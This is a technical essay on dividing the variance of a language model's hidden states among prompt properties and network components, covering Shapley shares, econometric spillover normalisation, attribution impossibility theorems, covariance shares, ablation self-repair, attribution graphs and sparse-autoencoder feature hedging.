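Country produces about 45 percent more variation in Gemini's answers than in human ones, but its percentage of the total is much lower for Gemini because the values produce so much more. The percentages alone would wrongly suggest that country affects Gemini's answers much less than human ones. Interpreting them requires the amounts, and the study rightly reports both.

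Even the percentages depend on how they are averaged. GPT-5-mini's 69.9 percent for values is the average of 15 percentages, one per question. Dividing the average amount for values, 0.351, by the average total, 0.468, gives 75 percent.

The list of sources may also inflate the share assigned to values. It has 21 entries for values, many presumably correlated, and only one for country, so the values could gain share in the same way as the copied harm columns. Treating each block as a single source would test this with only seven regressions. The contrast between humans and models is more reliable than any single percentage, because the same list is used for all of them.

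The amounts in the table come from a further step, rescaling. Suchecki and Florès computed the Shapley shares from the fit of a ridge regression on the full sample, but they wanted amounts that added up to the variance explained in held-out data. So they converted the fitted shares to fractions and multiplied these by the held-out total:

amount for an attribute = (fitted share / fitted R²) × held-out explained variance

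Rescaling the fitted shares to add up to the total variance explained on new data assumes that every attribute loses the same fraction of its contribution. Overfitting usually inflates some shares more than others. An attribute with many columns fits more noise than one with few, so its fitted share is too large relative to the others, and it remains so after rescaling.

This went badly wrong in the earlier example of 500 prompts, where the sources were a single harm rating and a 200-column embedding that contained the hostility score and 199 dimensions of noise.

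| | Harm rating | Hostility embedding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected fitted shares | 0.223 | 0.413 | 0.636 |
| Rescaled to the true R² | 0.137 | 0.253 | 0.391 |
| True shares | 0.250 | 0.140 | 0.391 |

The rescaled shares add up to the right total, but they are almost exactly reversed among the sources. Adjusting the R² of each regression before computing the shares would avoid this.

In the persona study the error is probably tiny, because 170 columns are few for 14,000 people. Fitted and held-out R² never differed by more than 0.026. Country has 27 of the 170 columns, so it should account for about 16 percent of the overfitting, but in the human data rescaling takes 32 percent of the correction from country's share. Rescaling therefore misplaces at most about 0.004 of the variance in a typical question. The error would be larger in a study that used the same procedure with 500 prompts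 and large embeddings.

Suchecki and Florès also tested whether GPT-5-mini used the leading attributes. For 1,000 personas, they withheld the three attributes with the largest shares for each question. About half of the variation that the persona had explained disappeared, and the remaining attributes made up for only 14 to 19 percent of what the three had contributed. The model had evidently been using the information in those three attributes. For this smaller sample, they computed new shares by cross-validation and warned against comparing them directly with the first set.

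### How econometricians ended up dividing by the row sum

Economists went through the same sequence of problems and fixes when they studied how financial crises spread. Their standard tool is a vector autoregression, which predicts each of several variables, such as the volatility of different markets, from the recent values of all of them. A forecast-error variance decomposition then divides the variance of one market's forecast errors among the unexpected changes, or shocks, in all the markets.

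Shocks to different markets tend to be correlated, so dividing the variance among them requires a convention. The older convention, the Cholesky decomposition, takes the markets in order and credits each with the variance that earlier ones leave unexplained. This is the same as entering sources in a regression one at a time. The shares add up to 1, but they depend on the order.

In 1998 Pesaran and Shin published a generalised version that doesn't. It imagines a typical shock to one market and lets the others move along with it as they usually do:

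share of i from j = (sum of the squared responses of i to a typical shock to j) / (variance of i's forecast error)

The sum runs over every step up to the forecast horizon. At a horizon of one step, the share is the squared correlation between the two markets' errors. The order no longer matters, but variance common to correlated shocks is counted more than once, so the shares no longer add up to 1.

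Diebold and Yilmaz's work began with conversations about the Asian currency collapses of 1997, as they recall in *On the Past, Present, and Future of the Diebold-Yilmaz Approach* (2022). They used the Cholesky decomposition in 2009 and switched to the generalised one in 2012, partly because it made the order irrelevant. They also wanted to describe the connections between markets without committing to a theory of their causes. They turned the generalised shares back into fractions by dividing each by the sum of its row, which contains all the shares for one market.

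Suppose h, x1 and x2 are three markets whose one-day forecast errors have the correlations from the running example. The table divides the variance of h's forecast error.

| | Cholesky: x1, x2, h | Cholesky: x2, x1, h | Generalised | Divided by row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From x1 | 0.360 | 0.141 | 0.360 | 0.224 |
| From x2 | 0.031 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.155 |
| From h itself | 0.609 | 0.609 | 1.000 | 0.621 |
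| Total | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.610 | 1.000 |

The 0.224 in the last column is a squared correlation divided by the sum of three squared correlations. It is no longer the variance that x1 explains in any regression, even though the column looks like a division of variance.

Comparing rows causes a bigger problem. Before the division, x1 and h each contribute 0.36 to the other, since correlation is symmetric. Dividing x1's row by its sum of 1.72 reduces h's contribution to x1 to 0.209, while x1's contribution to h becomes 0.224. An economist who subtracts one from the other, as is common in this literature, would conclude that x1 transmits more risk to h than it receives from h, even though the difference comes entirely from the row sums.

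Caloia, Cipollini and Muzzioli (2019), in *How do normalization schemes affect net spillovers?*, measured how often this happens. They simulated five variables 1,000 times in each of several scenarios and calculated whether each variable was a net transmitter or receiver. At a two-day horizon, dividing by row sums reversed the sign for an average of 439 out of 5,000 results. In all but one scenario, it changed the ranking of the variables in more than 870 of 1,000 simulations. Dividing by column sums, which Diebold and Yilmaz had mentioned as an alternative, reversed the sign almost half the time.

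Caloia and colleagues then repeated the 2012 study of American stocks, bonds, currencies and commodities. All four markets kept the same sign, but bonds and commodities swapped places in the ranking. They recommend dividing the whole table by one number, such as its largest row sum. This can't change a sign or a ranking, although only one row then adds up to 1. Their benchmark is the undivided table, so this method was certain to score perfectly. The simulations measure how much dividing by row sums distorts the generalised shares, but they don't test whether those shares are a good measure of risk.

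Not dividing the shares by their total also has a drawback. In *Variance Decomposition Networks*, an International Monetary Fund paper on up to 402 financial firms, Chan-Lau (2017) found totals ranging from below 0.01 to above 1. Chan-Lau also gives a hypothetical case in which the total falls from 2 to 0.5 between two periods. One firm's percentage of the total rises from 20 to 50 while its raw contribution falls from 0.40 to 0.25, so it isn't obvious whether a regulator should worry more or less about the firm.

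Chan-Lau's solution was to use a decomposition by Lanne and Nyberg, whose shares add up to 1 by construction. Its rankings were very different from those produced by dividing by the row sum, with at most half of the 50 riskiest firms in common. This is puzzling, because Caloia and colleagues show that the two methods are identical in a linear model. The formula printed in Chan-Lau's paper leaves out the squares, which may partly explain the difference. Dividing by row sums remains common. *Contemporaneous Transmission Networks and Systemic Risk in European Banking* (2026) does so in its comparison with the Diebold-Yilmaz method, and cautions that a bank's total contribution to the others can exceed 100 percent.

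### Why analysts still want a sum

Diebold and Yilmaz liked variance decompositions because a fraction of variance means the same thing for every variable, whatever its units. The same holds for hidden states, so the percentage of variance that harmfulness explains in layer 5 can be compared directly with the percentage in layer 20. The coefficients for harmfulness are harder to compare because the numbers in layer 20 may be ten times larger.

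Requiring shares to add up to the total also prevents double counting. Measured separately, harmfulness explains 36 percent of the variance and hostility explains 25 percent. Readers might add these figures and get 61 percent, but the two together explain 39 percent. If the harmfulness column appeared five times, the separate figures for those copies would add up to 180 percent.

The damage from forcing shares to add up to the total is also limited. Grömping notes that in all the standard variance decompositions, if the sources fall into groups that are uncorrelated with each other, the shares in each group add up to what that group explains. Copying harmfulness can therefore reduce the shares only of sources correlated with it, directly or through other sources. Balanced prompts protect the shares from a badly chosen list of sources as well as from the mixed term.

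For ordinary prompts, an analyst can print each source's share next to its unique variance and the R² it gets as the only predictor. If somebody adds a copy of harmfulness, the unique variance of harmfulness drops to zero, which is a clear sign that another column contains the same information.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some feature attribution methods in machine learning also require shares to add up to a total. Feature attribution explains a single prediction, such as a bank's decision on one loan, by giving each input a number. A method is complete if these numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over some baseline, such as the training data. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients are both complete.

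In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine whether attributions can show how a small change in one input would change the prediction, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chances. They prove that for any method that is complete (its shares add up to the total) and linear, a test based only on the attributions can't be guaranteed to do better than random guessing. In the worst case, its true positive rate is no higher than its false positive rate.

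Linear here doesn't mean that the model is linear. It means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, the method gives each input the same number as it would if that function were the whole model. Together with completeness, this fixes the attribution of income in such a model:

attribution of income = (income's function at this applicant's income) − (its average over the baseline)

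The proof relies on the attribution's dependence on the model's average output. If a higher income helps this applicant in one model, we can change that model's output only for people with very different incomes. This changes the average, and therefore the attribution, but leaves the output for this applicant and similar ones the same. The right change can produce any attribution, and the same is true for a model in which a higher income hurts. Two models can therefore have identical attributions even though a raise would help the applicant in one and hurt the applicant in the other.

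This requires two assumptions. The baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to include ones that behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't. Bilodeau and colleagues say most attribution methods work correctly for linear models.

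The paper also examines average performance, since a worst case may not be typical. In a family of very simple curved models, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. In neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at finding the direction in which to change an input and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. Simpler methods such as the gradient often did better on tabular data, though not on images. The paper recommends defining the question and then querying the model directly with many altered inputs.

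The theorems don't apply directly to shares of variance, which describe a set of prompts instead of one prediction and add up to a different total. They also require a richer class of models than linear regressions. An analyst who knows a linear regression's coefficients knows how the predicted h changes with each source.

However, the shares alone are less informative than the coefficients. Two uncorrelated sources with coefficients of 0.500 and 0.375 have the same Shapley shares as harmfulness and hostility, whose coefficients are 0.469 and 0.219, even though the second source has a much stronger effect in the uncorrelated pair. The shares also don't show the direction of an effect, because reversing the hostility scale changes the sign of its coefficient but does not change its share.

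The main idea of the proof carries over to nonlinear models. A Shapley effect averages over all the prompts, so a network's response to a small change in one prompt could be very different without much change in the effect. An analyst who wants to know about that prompt should edit it and run the network again.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are collinear, no ranking can be faithful to each trained model, stable under retraining, and complete. They formally verified the proof in the programming language Lean. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs, so the theorem isn't about shares that must add up to a total. Equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model can change with retraining. They found this instability in 68 percent of 77 public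 datasets. The paper also says Bilodeau and colleagues proved that linearity can't coexist with completeness in the sense of adding up to the total, which is incorrect, since SHAP has both.

One proposed remedy is to average attributions over at least 25 trained models and report ties. Shapley values already give exact copies equal shares of R², as with the two harm columns, which get 0.143 each. Near copies will usually get slightly different shares, so an analyst should check that the bootstrap interval for the difference excludes zero before ranking one above the other.

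## Dividing a hidden state among the network's own components

The sources so far, such as harmfulness, have been properties of prompts, and they left much of the variance of h unexplained. An analyst can also divide a hidden state among the parts of the network that produce it. These parts' outputs add up exactly to the hidden state, so nothing is left unexplained and there are no coefficients to estimate. But the outputs are usually correlated, so their variances don't add up to the variance of the hidden state, and the analyst again needs a convention for dividing the difference among them.

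### The residual stream

Most language models keep a running total at each token position, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the network looks up for that token. In each layer, several attention heads bring in information from this and earlier positions and add their output vectors to the total. A feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, then adds another. Apart from some constant vectors,

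hidden state = embedding + attention head outputs + feed-forward outputs

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of conflicting facts in a model's memory, uses this sum to divide a model's logits, the scores it converts into next-token probabilities. The parts added up to the real logits to within 0.0001. The same sum works for a position along one direction, like h, because an analyst can project each output onto that direction separately.

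The sum attributes information to the component that wrote it into the stream, even if it came from elsewhere. If an attention head brings in a signal of harmfulness and a later feed-forward layer adds a second copy of it, the second copy counts as the feed-forward layer's contribution.

Later components also tend to write larger outputs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues note in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that in many models the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth. One conjecture is that layers drown out old information instead of erasing it. An early head's share of the variance can therefore shrink from layer to layer even though its output remains in the stream unchanged.

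### Dividing by input token

The hidden state is also an exact sum over the tokens of the prompt. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, showed how to calculate each token's part:

1. Assign each embedding to its own token.
2. At each attention head, keep the attention weights at their actual values. The head's output is then a weighted sum of vectors from this and earlier positions, so each token's part can pass through it separately.
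3. At each normalisation step, where the network divides a vector by its standard deviation, divide every part by the standard deviation of the whole vector.
4. In each feed-forward layer, replace the curved activation function with its tangent line at the actual input. Multiply each part by the slope, and put the intercept into a separate bias term.

The result is exact because the tangent line has the same value as the curve at that point. To measure a token's importance, Oh and Schuler subtracted its contribution from the logits and calculated how much the log-probability of the next word fell. In OPT-125M, a small model, this measure correlated only weakly with attention weights, which people often use for the same purpose. The most important context words were mainly ones that often occur with the predicted word. Grammatical links and references to the same person or thing mattered less.

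Subtracting a token's part is different from deleting the token from the prompt. The attention weights and slopes depend on all the tokens, but subtraction leaves them unchanged. If the word "not" changes which words a head attends to, the decomposition attributes the result to those words instead of "not".

Later methods keep the additive parts and change how analysts use them. *DePass* (2025) carries the parts through the network in a single pass and can project them onto any chosen direction at a given layer, which an analyst of h needs. *LaTIM* (2025) extends token-wise decomposition to Mamba models, which don't use attention. It describes scoring each part by the length of its vector or by its contribution to the logit. Length ignores direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other out both get high scores.

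### Covariance shares

Suppose that h is the sum of two outputs, one from an attention head and one from a later feed-forward layer. Along the chosen direction, the head's output has a variance of 4 and the feed-forward output has a variance of 2.25, with a correlation of −0.8 between them. The standard deviations are 2 and 1.5, so the covariance is −0.8 × 2 × 1.5 = −2.4, and

Var(h) = 4 + 2.25 + 2 × (−2.4) = 1.45

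The two outputs add up on every prompt, but h varies less than either of them because they usually pull in opposite directions.

Economists have the same problem with income, which is an exact sum of earnings, investment income, transfer payments and so on. Shorrocks (1982), in *Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components*, worked out from basic principles how much each source contributes to inequality. The rule that came out of this work gives each part its covariance with the total:

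share of a part = Cov(part, h) / Var(h)

A part's covariance with h is its own variance plus its covariance with each of the other parts. The head gets 4 − 2.4 = 1.6, or 110 percent of the variance of h. The feed-forward layer gets 2.25 − 2.4 = −0.15, or −10 percent. For a whole hidden state, the analyst adds up the covariances over all dimensions before dividing by the total variance. A component that writes the same vector on every prompt gets zero, however long the vector is.

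Fields (2003) applied this approach to earnings equations in *Accounting for Income Inequality and Its Change*. Each regression term, a coefficient times a variable, counts as one part of the total, and its covariance share equals Pratt's measure.

### Two Shapley games

A component's covariance share, which can be negative, is its Shapley value when the value of a set of components is the variance of the sum of their outputs. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) proves this for investment portfolios, and Auvray and Trannoy had already found it for income in 1992.

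The proof is short. Adding part i to a set of other parts raises the variance of their sum by

Var(i) + 2 × (sum of i's covariances with the parts already in the set)

Across all possible orders, each other part comes before i half the time. Averaging therefore turns the 2 into a 1 and extends the sum to all the other parts, which gives Var(i) plus i's covariances with them, or Cov(i, h). The proof makes no assumption about how the outputs are distributed. Even for a thousand components, one table of covariances is enough, with no need to enumerate the orders.

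The Shapley shares of R² come from a different game, in which a set's value is the variance of h that a regression on its members explains.

| Components in the set | Variance of their sum | Variance explained by regression |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 0.64 |
| Feed-forward layer | 2.25 | 0.01 |
| Both | 1.45 | 1.45 |

In the partial-sum game, the head adds 4 if it enters first and 1.45 − 2.25 = −0.80 if it enters second, for an average of 1.6. In the regression game, it adds 0.64 if it enters first and 1.44 if it enters second, for an average of 1.04. The head and the feed-forward layer therefore receive 72 and 28 percent in the regression game, compared with 110 and −10 percent in the partial-sum game.

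The games differ in what happens to the remaining component when one is missing. The partial-sum game deletes the feed-forward output and leaves the head's output unchanged, so the variance rises to 4. The regression game refits, predicting h from the head's output alone. A head output of 1 usually comes with a feed-forward output of about −0.6, so the best prediction is 0.4 times the head's output, with variance 0.4² × 4 = 0.64. Adding a source to a refitted regression never reduces the variance it explains, so only the partial-sum game can produce negative shares, as Owen and Prieur note in comparing the games.

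The network doesn't refit its weights when a component is missing, so the partial-sum game is closer to what the network computes. The regression game measures how much an observer could learn about h from a component's output. It can credit a component that writes nothing along the chosen direction if the component's activity is correlated with h, just as the malice rating earlier got a Shapley share without affecting h. The partial-sum game gives such a component zero, which seems right when the outputs add up to h by construction.

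Covariance shares also avoid the problem with copied sources. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that when several parts are merged into one, the merged part's share is the sum of their separate shares. An attention layer's share is therefore the sum of its heads' shares, and dividing one component more finely doesn't change the other components' shares.

### Reading a negative share

A negative share means that a component's output tends to be low when h is high. In a portfolio, an asset with a negative share is a hedge, and Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues describe the negative value as a reward for reducing risk. In a network, a negative share is a sign that the component cancels some of the other components' output, which a list of squared correlations would not show. The feed-forward layer's squared correlation with h is 0.007, but the variance of h would nearly triple without that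 layer's output.

The size of the share doesn't reliably show how much cancellation there is, though. If the feed-forward output had a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 1.5, its variance would be 2.56 and its covariance with the head −2.56. Its share would be zero and the head's would be 100 percent, although deleting the feed-forward output would raise the total variance from 1.44 to 4. With a slightly larger standard deviation, the share would turn positive. A negative share shows cancellation, but a zero or positive one doesn't rule it out, so an analyst should look at the covariances between pairs of components as well as the totals.

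Percentages become hard to interpret when cancellation is nearly complete. With a correlation of −0.99 and the original standard deviations, the variance of h is 0.31 and the shares are 332 and −232 percent. The shares are this large mainly because h hardly varies, and small changes in the set of prompts could alter them a lot.

A negative share also doesn't mean that one component responds to the other. The head might write a positive value when a request is harmful, and the feed-forward layer a negative one when the wording is hostile. Harm and hostility go together in ordinary prompts, so the outputs would partly cancel even if neither component affected the other. In a set of prompts balanced to remove that correlation, the shares would be 64 and 36 percent in both games. But if the feed-forward layer reads the head's output and writes a value of the opposite sign, the outputs would still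 partly cancel in the balanced set.

### Self-repair after ablation

The obvious way to check a component's importance is ablation, which means replacing its output with zero, its average or its value on another prompt. Other components often change in response and partly make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses a formula from Rushing and Nanda's 2024 work to measure it:

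change in logit ≈ −(direct effect of the component) + self-repair

If a head directly contributes 2 to a logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5, self-repair is 1.5. The ablation alone would therefore underestimate the head's direct contribution by three quarters. This error can change with training. When the same study fine-tuned a model on sentences in which it had to name the right one of two people, self-repair for one head rose steadily, then changed abruptly.

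Much of the early evidence for self-repair comes from the indirect object identification task, in which a model completes a sentence with the correct name. In GPT-2 Small, researchers found backup heads that supply the name when the main heads are removed. Later work described a similar response to removing layers, called the "Hydra effect". Rushing and Nanda found late neurons that counteract a head's output, and do so less when the head is removed. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

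Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to step in after an ablation were already working against the ablated component. They call these components counterweights. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, because it compares only the intact and ablated states. So they varied the strength of the signal gradually. A backup's contribution should stay flat until the signal is lost and then rise, while a counterweight's should change linearly from the start.

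Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a task in which the models classified statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons to their normal values, to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and to the midpoint between the two. They then fitted a straight line to the contribution of each of 81 later components.

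The contribution changed reliably with the signal in 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced it. The lines also predicted new measurements at intermediate strengths, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads testable on the naming task followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

This is strong evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these components, but it doesn't show that most self-repair in language models works this way. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 reflects that choice. The responses are also linear only for signals within the natural range, and level off beyond it.

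Suppose the feed-forward layer in the example reads the head's output and writes −0.6 times that output, plus an independent term with a variance of 0.81. The layer then acts as a counterweight, so raising the head's output by 1 raises h by only 0.4. Holding the head's output constant reduces the variance of h to 0.81, whereas deleting only the head's term from the sum would leave 2.25. In an ablation study, the layer would appear to repair 60 percent of the damage from removing the head, but it would only have stopped cancelling the head's output.

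In this case the regression with the head alone gives the correct total effect, because its coefficient is also 0.4. If the outputs were correlated only because harm and hostility go together, the coefficient would still be 0.4, but holding the head constant would leave the feed-forward output unchanged and the variance at 2.25. The covariances are identical in both cases, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

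Removing components one at a time also fails when two of them can do the same job. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right name, ablating only one does no damage, so both seem useless until someone ablates them together. Ahmad and colleagues saw a milder version in the models with two main neurons. Slightly weakening both signals together moved the later components by more than the sum of the two separate effects, because when only one signal was weakened, the other neuron kept supplying part of it. An analyst who suspects redundancy should therefore ablate groups as well as single components.

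### Attribution graphs

Whole heads and layers do many unrelated things, so researchers often divide the computation into smaller units called features, which are active on relatively few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates the outputs of the feed-forward layers with sums of such features. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph showing how tokens and features contribute to other features and to the output. For example, when a model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan promote features related to basketball, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football".

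The edges of the graph are another exact sum. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the feed-forward layers perfectly, so Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part on each prompt as error nodes. They also hold the attention patterns and the scaling in the normalisation steps at their actual values. The input to each feature is then

input = sum over earlier nodes of (activation of the node × weight of its connection)

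Each product is one edge, positive or negative. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show where their contributions come from. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. In one disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

A graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of each edge's weight and divide it by the total for the receiving node, so that the node's incoming edges add up to 1. They then multiply these fractions along every path from a node to the output and add up the products to get the node's influence score. They remove the nodes with the lowest scores, which by default cuts the number of nodes about tenfold.

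Taking absolute values hides cancellation. If a feature receives 2 from one node and −1.2 from another on some prompt, its input is 0.8, but the normalised edges are 62.5 and 37.5 percent, as if both nodes had helped to activate it. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would give the positive node 100 percent and leave out the opposing one. If two more nodes contribute 1.6 and −1.6, the input is still 0.8, but the first two nodes' percentages are halved even though their contributions are the same, because all the percentages must sum to 100.

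Correlated inputs with the same sign cause less trouble. If the contribution of 2 came from two similar features contributing 1 each, each would get 31.25 percent and the opposing node would keep its 37.5 percent. A single feature in the group can still look unimportant, and pruning might remove it. Ameisen and colleagues combine features with related roles into "supernodes", but they do this by hand because no automatic method worked well enough.

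The normalisation can also make the errors look smaller. If an error node adds 0.2 to the 2 and −1.2 above, it supplies a fifth of the new input of 1.0 but only 6 percent of the absolute total. Ameisen and colleagues use the normalised edges to calculate a "completeness" score for each graph, which measures how much of the input to influential nodes comes from something other than error nodes. One example from an 18-layer research model scored 0.80. Because the edges are normalised, this shouldn't be read as an R² of 0.80.

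A node could have a high influence score but no net effect if its opposing paths cancel out. To test the scores, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the later features changed. The size of the change had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with influence, and the examples they plotted contained relatively few features with high influence and little effect. Complete cancellation therefore seems uncommon, although the scores don't show where it occurs.

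Stronger suppression may not appear in the graph. The graphs show only active features, and a feature whose negative inputs outweigh its positive ones is usually inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress features that represent being unable to answer. An analyst who wants to know why a model answers a question instead of declining would need to look for the suppressed features deliberately, for instance by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person.

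Holding the attention patterns constant also leaves out how the model computed them. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph shows that information came from the correct option, but not how the model determined which option was correct. The edges can account for all of a feature's input and still omit the step the analyst wanted to understand.

### Correlated features in sparse autoencoders

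The network's architecture determines its heads and layers, but another trained model identifies its features, and correlations can distort these features before anyone divides the variance. The best evidence of this distortion concerns sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and ideally represents one feature.

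Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an autoencoder with too few latents mixes correlated features. One of their toy examples has two perpendicular features of length 1 and a single latent. The first feature occurs alone in 30 percent of inputs and together with the second in 10 percent. The second never occurs alone.

Ideally the latent would represent only the first feature, which leaves an average squared error of 0.100, all from the missing second feature. Tilting the latent towards the second feature makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the first occurs alone but much better when both occur. The best tilt gives the second feature 30 percent of the first one's weight and lowers the error to 0.070. Training to minimise the squared error therefore favours a mixture, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. When features tend not to occur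 together, the latent includes a negative amount of the other feature instead.

Hedging can create cancellation that is absent from the network itself. When only the first feature is present, the tilted latent's reconstruction also contains 0.28 of the second. The hidden state contains none of the second feature, so the error term must be −0.28 in that direction. An analyst who divided the variance in that direction would find two opposing sources that the network doesn't have. Cross-layer transcoders also learn by minimising squared error, so they presumably have similar problems.

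To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained autoencoders, continued the training and measured how far the old latents moved along the directions of the new ones. They then subtracted the movement expected along random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained at 65,536.

A larger dictionary has a different problem, feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over cases from a general one. A latent for American cities might fail to respond to New York because New York has its own latent. The variance share assigned to "American cities" would then leave out some of the best-known ones. Ameisen and colleagues saw a related effect in their transcoders. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Features became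 more specific as the transcoder grew. Covariance shares are additive, so an analyst who can identify the related latents can still combine their shares.

The number of latents allowed to be active at once also matters. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used a toy model with five features and enough latents for all of them, but allowed an average of only 1.8 active latents per input when the correct number was 2. Latents again mixed in positive amounts of positively correlated features and negative amounts of negatively correlated ones. The mixing disappeared when the correlation was zero.

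A high R² doesn't rule out these problems. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests autoencoders on artificial data with known features. When those features were more strongly correlated, the autoencoders explained more variance but scored slightly lower at detecting the true features. An autoencoder can therefore use correlations to reconstruct hidden states better while its latents become worse sources to divide variance among. Before dividing variance this way, an analyst should check what each latent responds to, particularly on prompts where the correlated features occur separately.

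## Checking the shares against interventions

An analyst can test a set of shares by changing one source and measuring how much h changes. The methods so far assign harmfulness between 0.141 and 0.360 of the variance of h, and this intervention can show which of these figures, if any, predicts the measured change. The analyst first has to define the share that a correct method should recover.

### What an intervention measures

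Suppose somebody could set the harmfulness of every prompt to the same value, let everything else follow as it normally would, and average h over the prompts. Repeating this for other values gives a series of averages. Their variance, with each value weighted by how often it occurs in ordinary prompts, is the numerator of

interventional share = variance of (mean of h when the source is set by hand) / variance of h

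Rane and colleagues use this definition as the ground truth for ICON, their method for auditing image classifiers. The formula behind Shapley effects looks almost the same, but it averages h over prompts that happen to be harmful. Those prompts also tend to be hostile, whether or not harmfulness causes the hostility.

When the effects are linear, the interventional share is the squared slope of h on the source. This share depends on the causal graph, and the table gives it for the three graphs that fit the running example. The table's "intrinsic" rows show a related quantity.

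| | Harmfulness causes hostility | Hostility causes harmfulness | A common cause drives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, set by hand | 0.360 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| Harmfulness, intrinsic | 0.360 | 0.141 | 0.088 |
| Hostility, set by hand | 0.048 | 0.250 | 0.048 |
| Hostility, intrinsic | 0.031 | 0.250 | 0.019 |

If harmfulness causes hostility, setting harmfulness also changes hostility, so harmfulness has a slope of 0.600 and a share of 0.600² = 0.360. Setting hostility doesn't change harmfulness, so hostility has a slope of 0.219 and a share of 0.219² = 0.048.

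Interventional shares don't have to add up to R². If harmfulness causes hostility, they add up to 0.408, more than the R² of 0.391, because both interventions move the part of hostility that harmfulness normally controls. If the two share a common cause, they add up to only 0.268, because neither intervention moves that cause. The Shapley shares of 0.250 and 0.140 don't match the interventional shares under any of the three graphs.

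### Intrinsic contributions

A source's intrinsic contribution excludes whatever the source inherits from its own causes. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020) proposed the idea in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) explain it in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* with a relay race in which runner A hands over the baton late, B then hands it over late, and C finishes late. B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay that B added to A's.

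To calculate this kind of share, the analyst writes each source as a function of its causes and an independent noise term, then measures how much variance each noise term contributes to h. The shares calculated earlier for the three causal graphs are of this kind, and hostility's share is 0.031 if harmfulness causes hostility. Setting hostility by hand gives 0.048 instead, because the intervention varies hostility over its full range.

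Janzing and colleagues also describe an intervention that matches the intrinsic contribution. It randomises a source to mimic its usual dependence on its causes, rather than fixing it at a chosen value. The joint distribution of the data therefore stays the same.

In nonlinear models, the contribution of one noise term can depend on which others the analyst has already counted. Janzing and colleagues average over all orders, as Shapley shares do. Saha and colleagues also offer an average over only the orders in which causes precede their effects. They show that this version needs no interventions and no equations for the sources, because it equals the sequential shares in causal order, which the analyst can estimate from ordinary data. It requires a known causal graph with no unobserved common causes, which few people studying prompts will have.

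The evidence that these contributions are accurate is thin. Saha and colleagues tested them on three small datasets for which the true contributions are unknown. They zeroed the features that each method ranked as unimportant and measured how much the network's output changed. Intrinsic contributions gave the smallest changes on two datasets and tied with most other methods on the third. This supports the ranking of the features but provides little evidence about the size of each contribution.

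Anyone who rewrites prompts should compare the results with the interventional share. The intrinsic contribution is better for finding where the variation in h originates.

### How ICON divides a layer's variance

ICON applies to whole layers and many correlated concepts at once, where a concept is a labelled property of an image, such as a ruler lying next to a mole. It first uses partial least squares, a method for relating two large tables of correlated variables:

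1. Find a weighted sum of the concepts and a direction in the layer such that the two have the largest possible covariance.
2. Remove the part of each table that this pair accounts for, and look for the next pair in what remains.
3. Stop when a new pair explains less than 1 percent of the total squared covariance between the tables.

The positions along the layer's successive directions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The concepts within each weighted sum can still overlap, so ICON has to divide the variance they share. For each direction, it enters the concepts into a regression one at a time, from largest squared weight to smallest. ICON therefore credits the strongest concept with all the variance it shares with weaker ones. It then adds up each concept's shares over all directions and reports the rest of the layer's variance as unexplained.

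When the target is a single number such as h, there is only one direction. ICON then enters harmfulness before hostility, because harmfulness has the higher correlation with h, and assigns them shares of 0.360 and 0.031, respectively.

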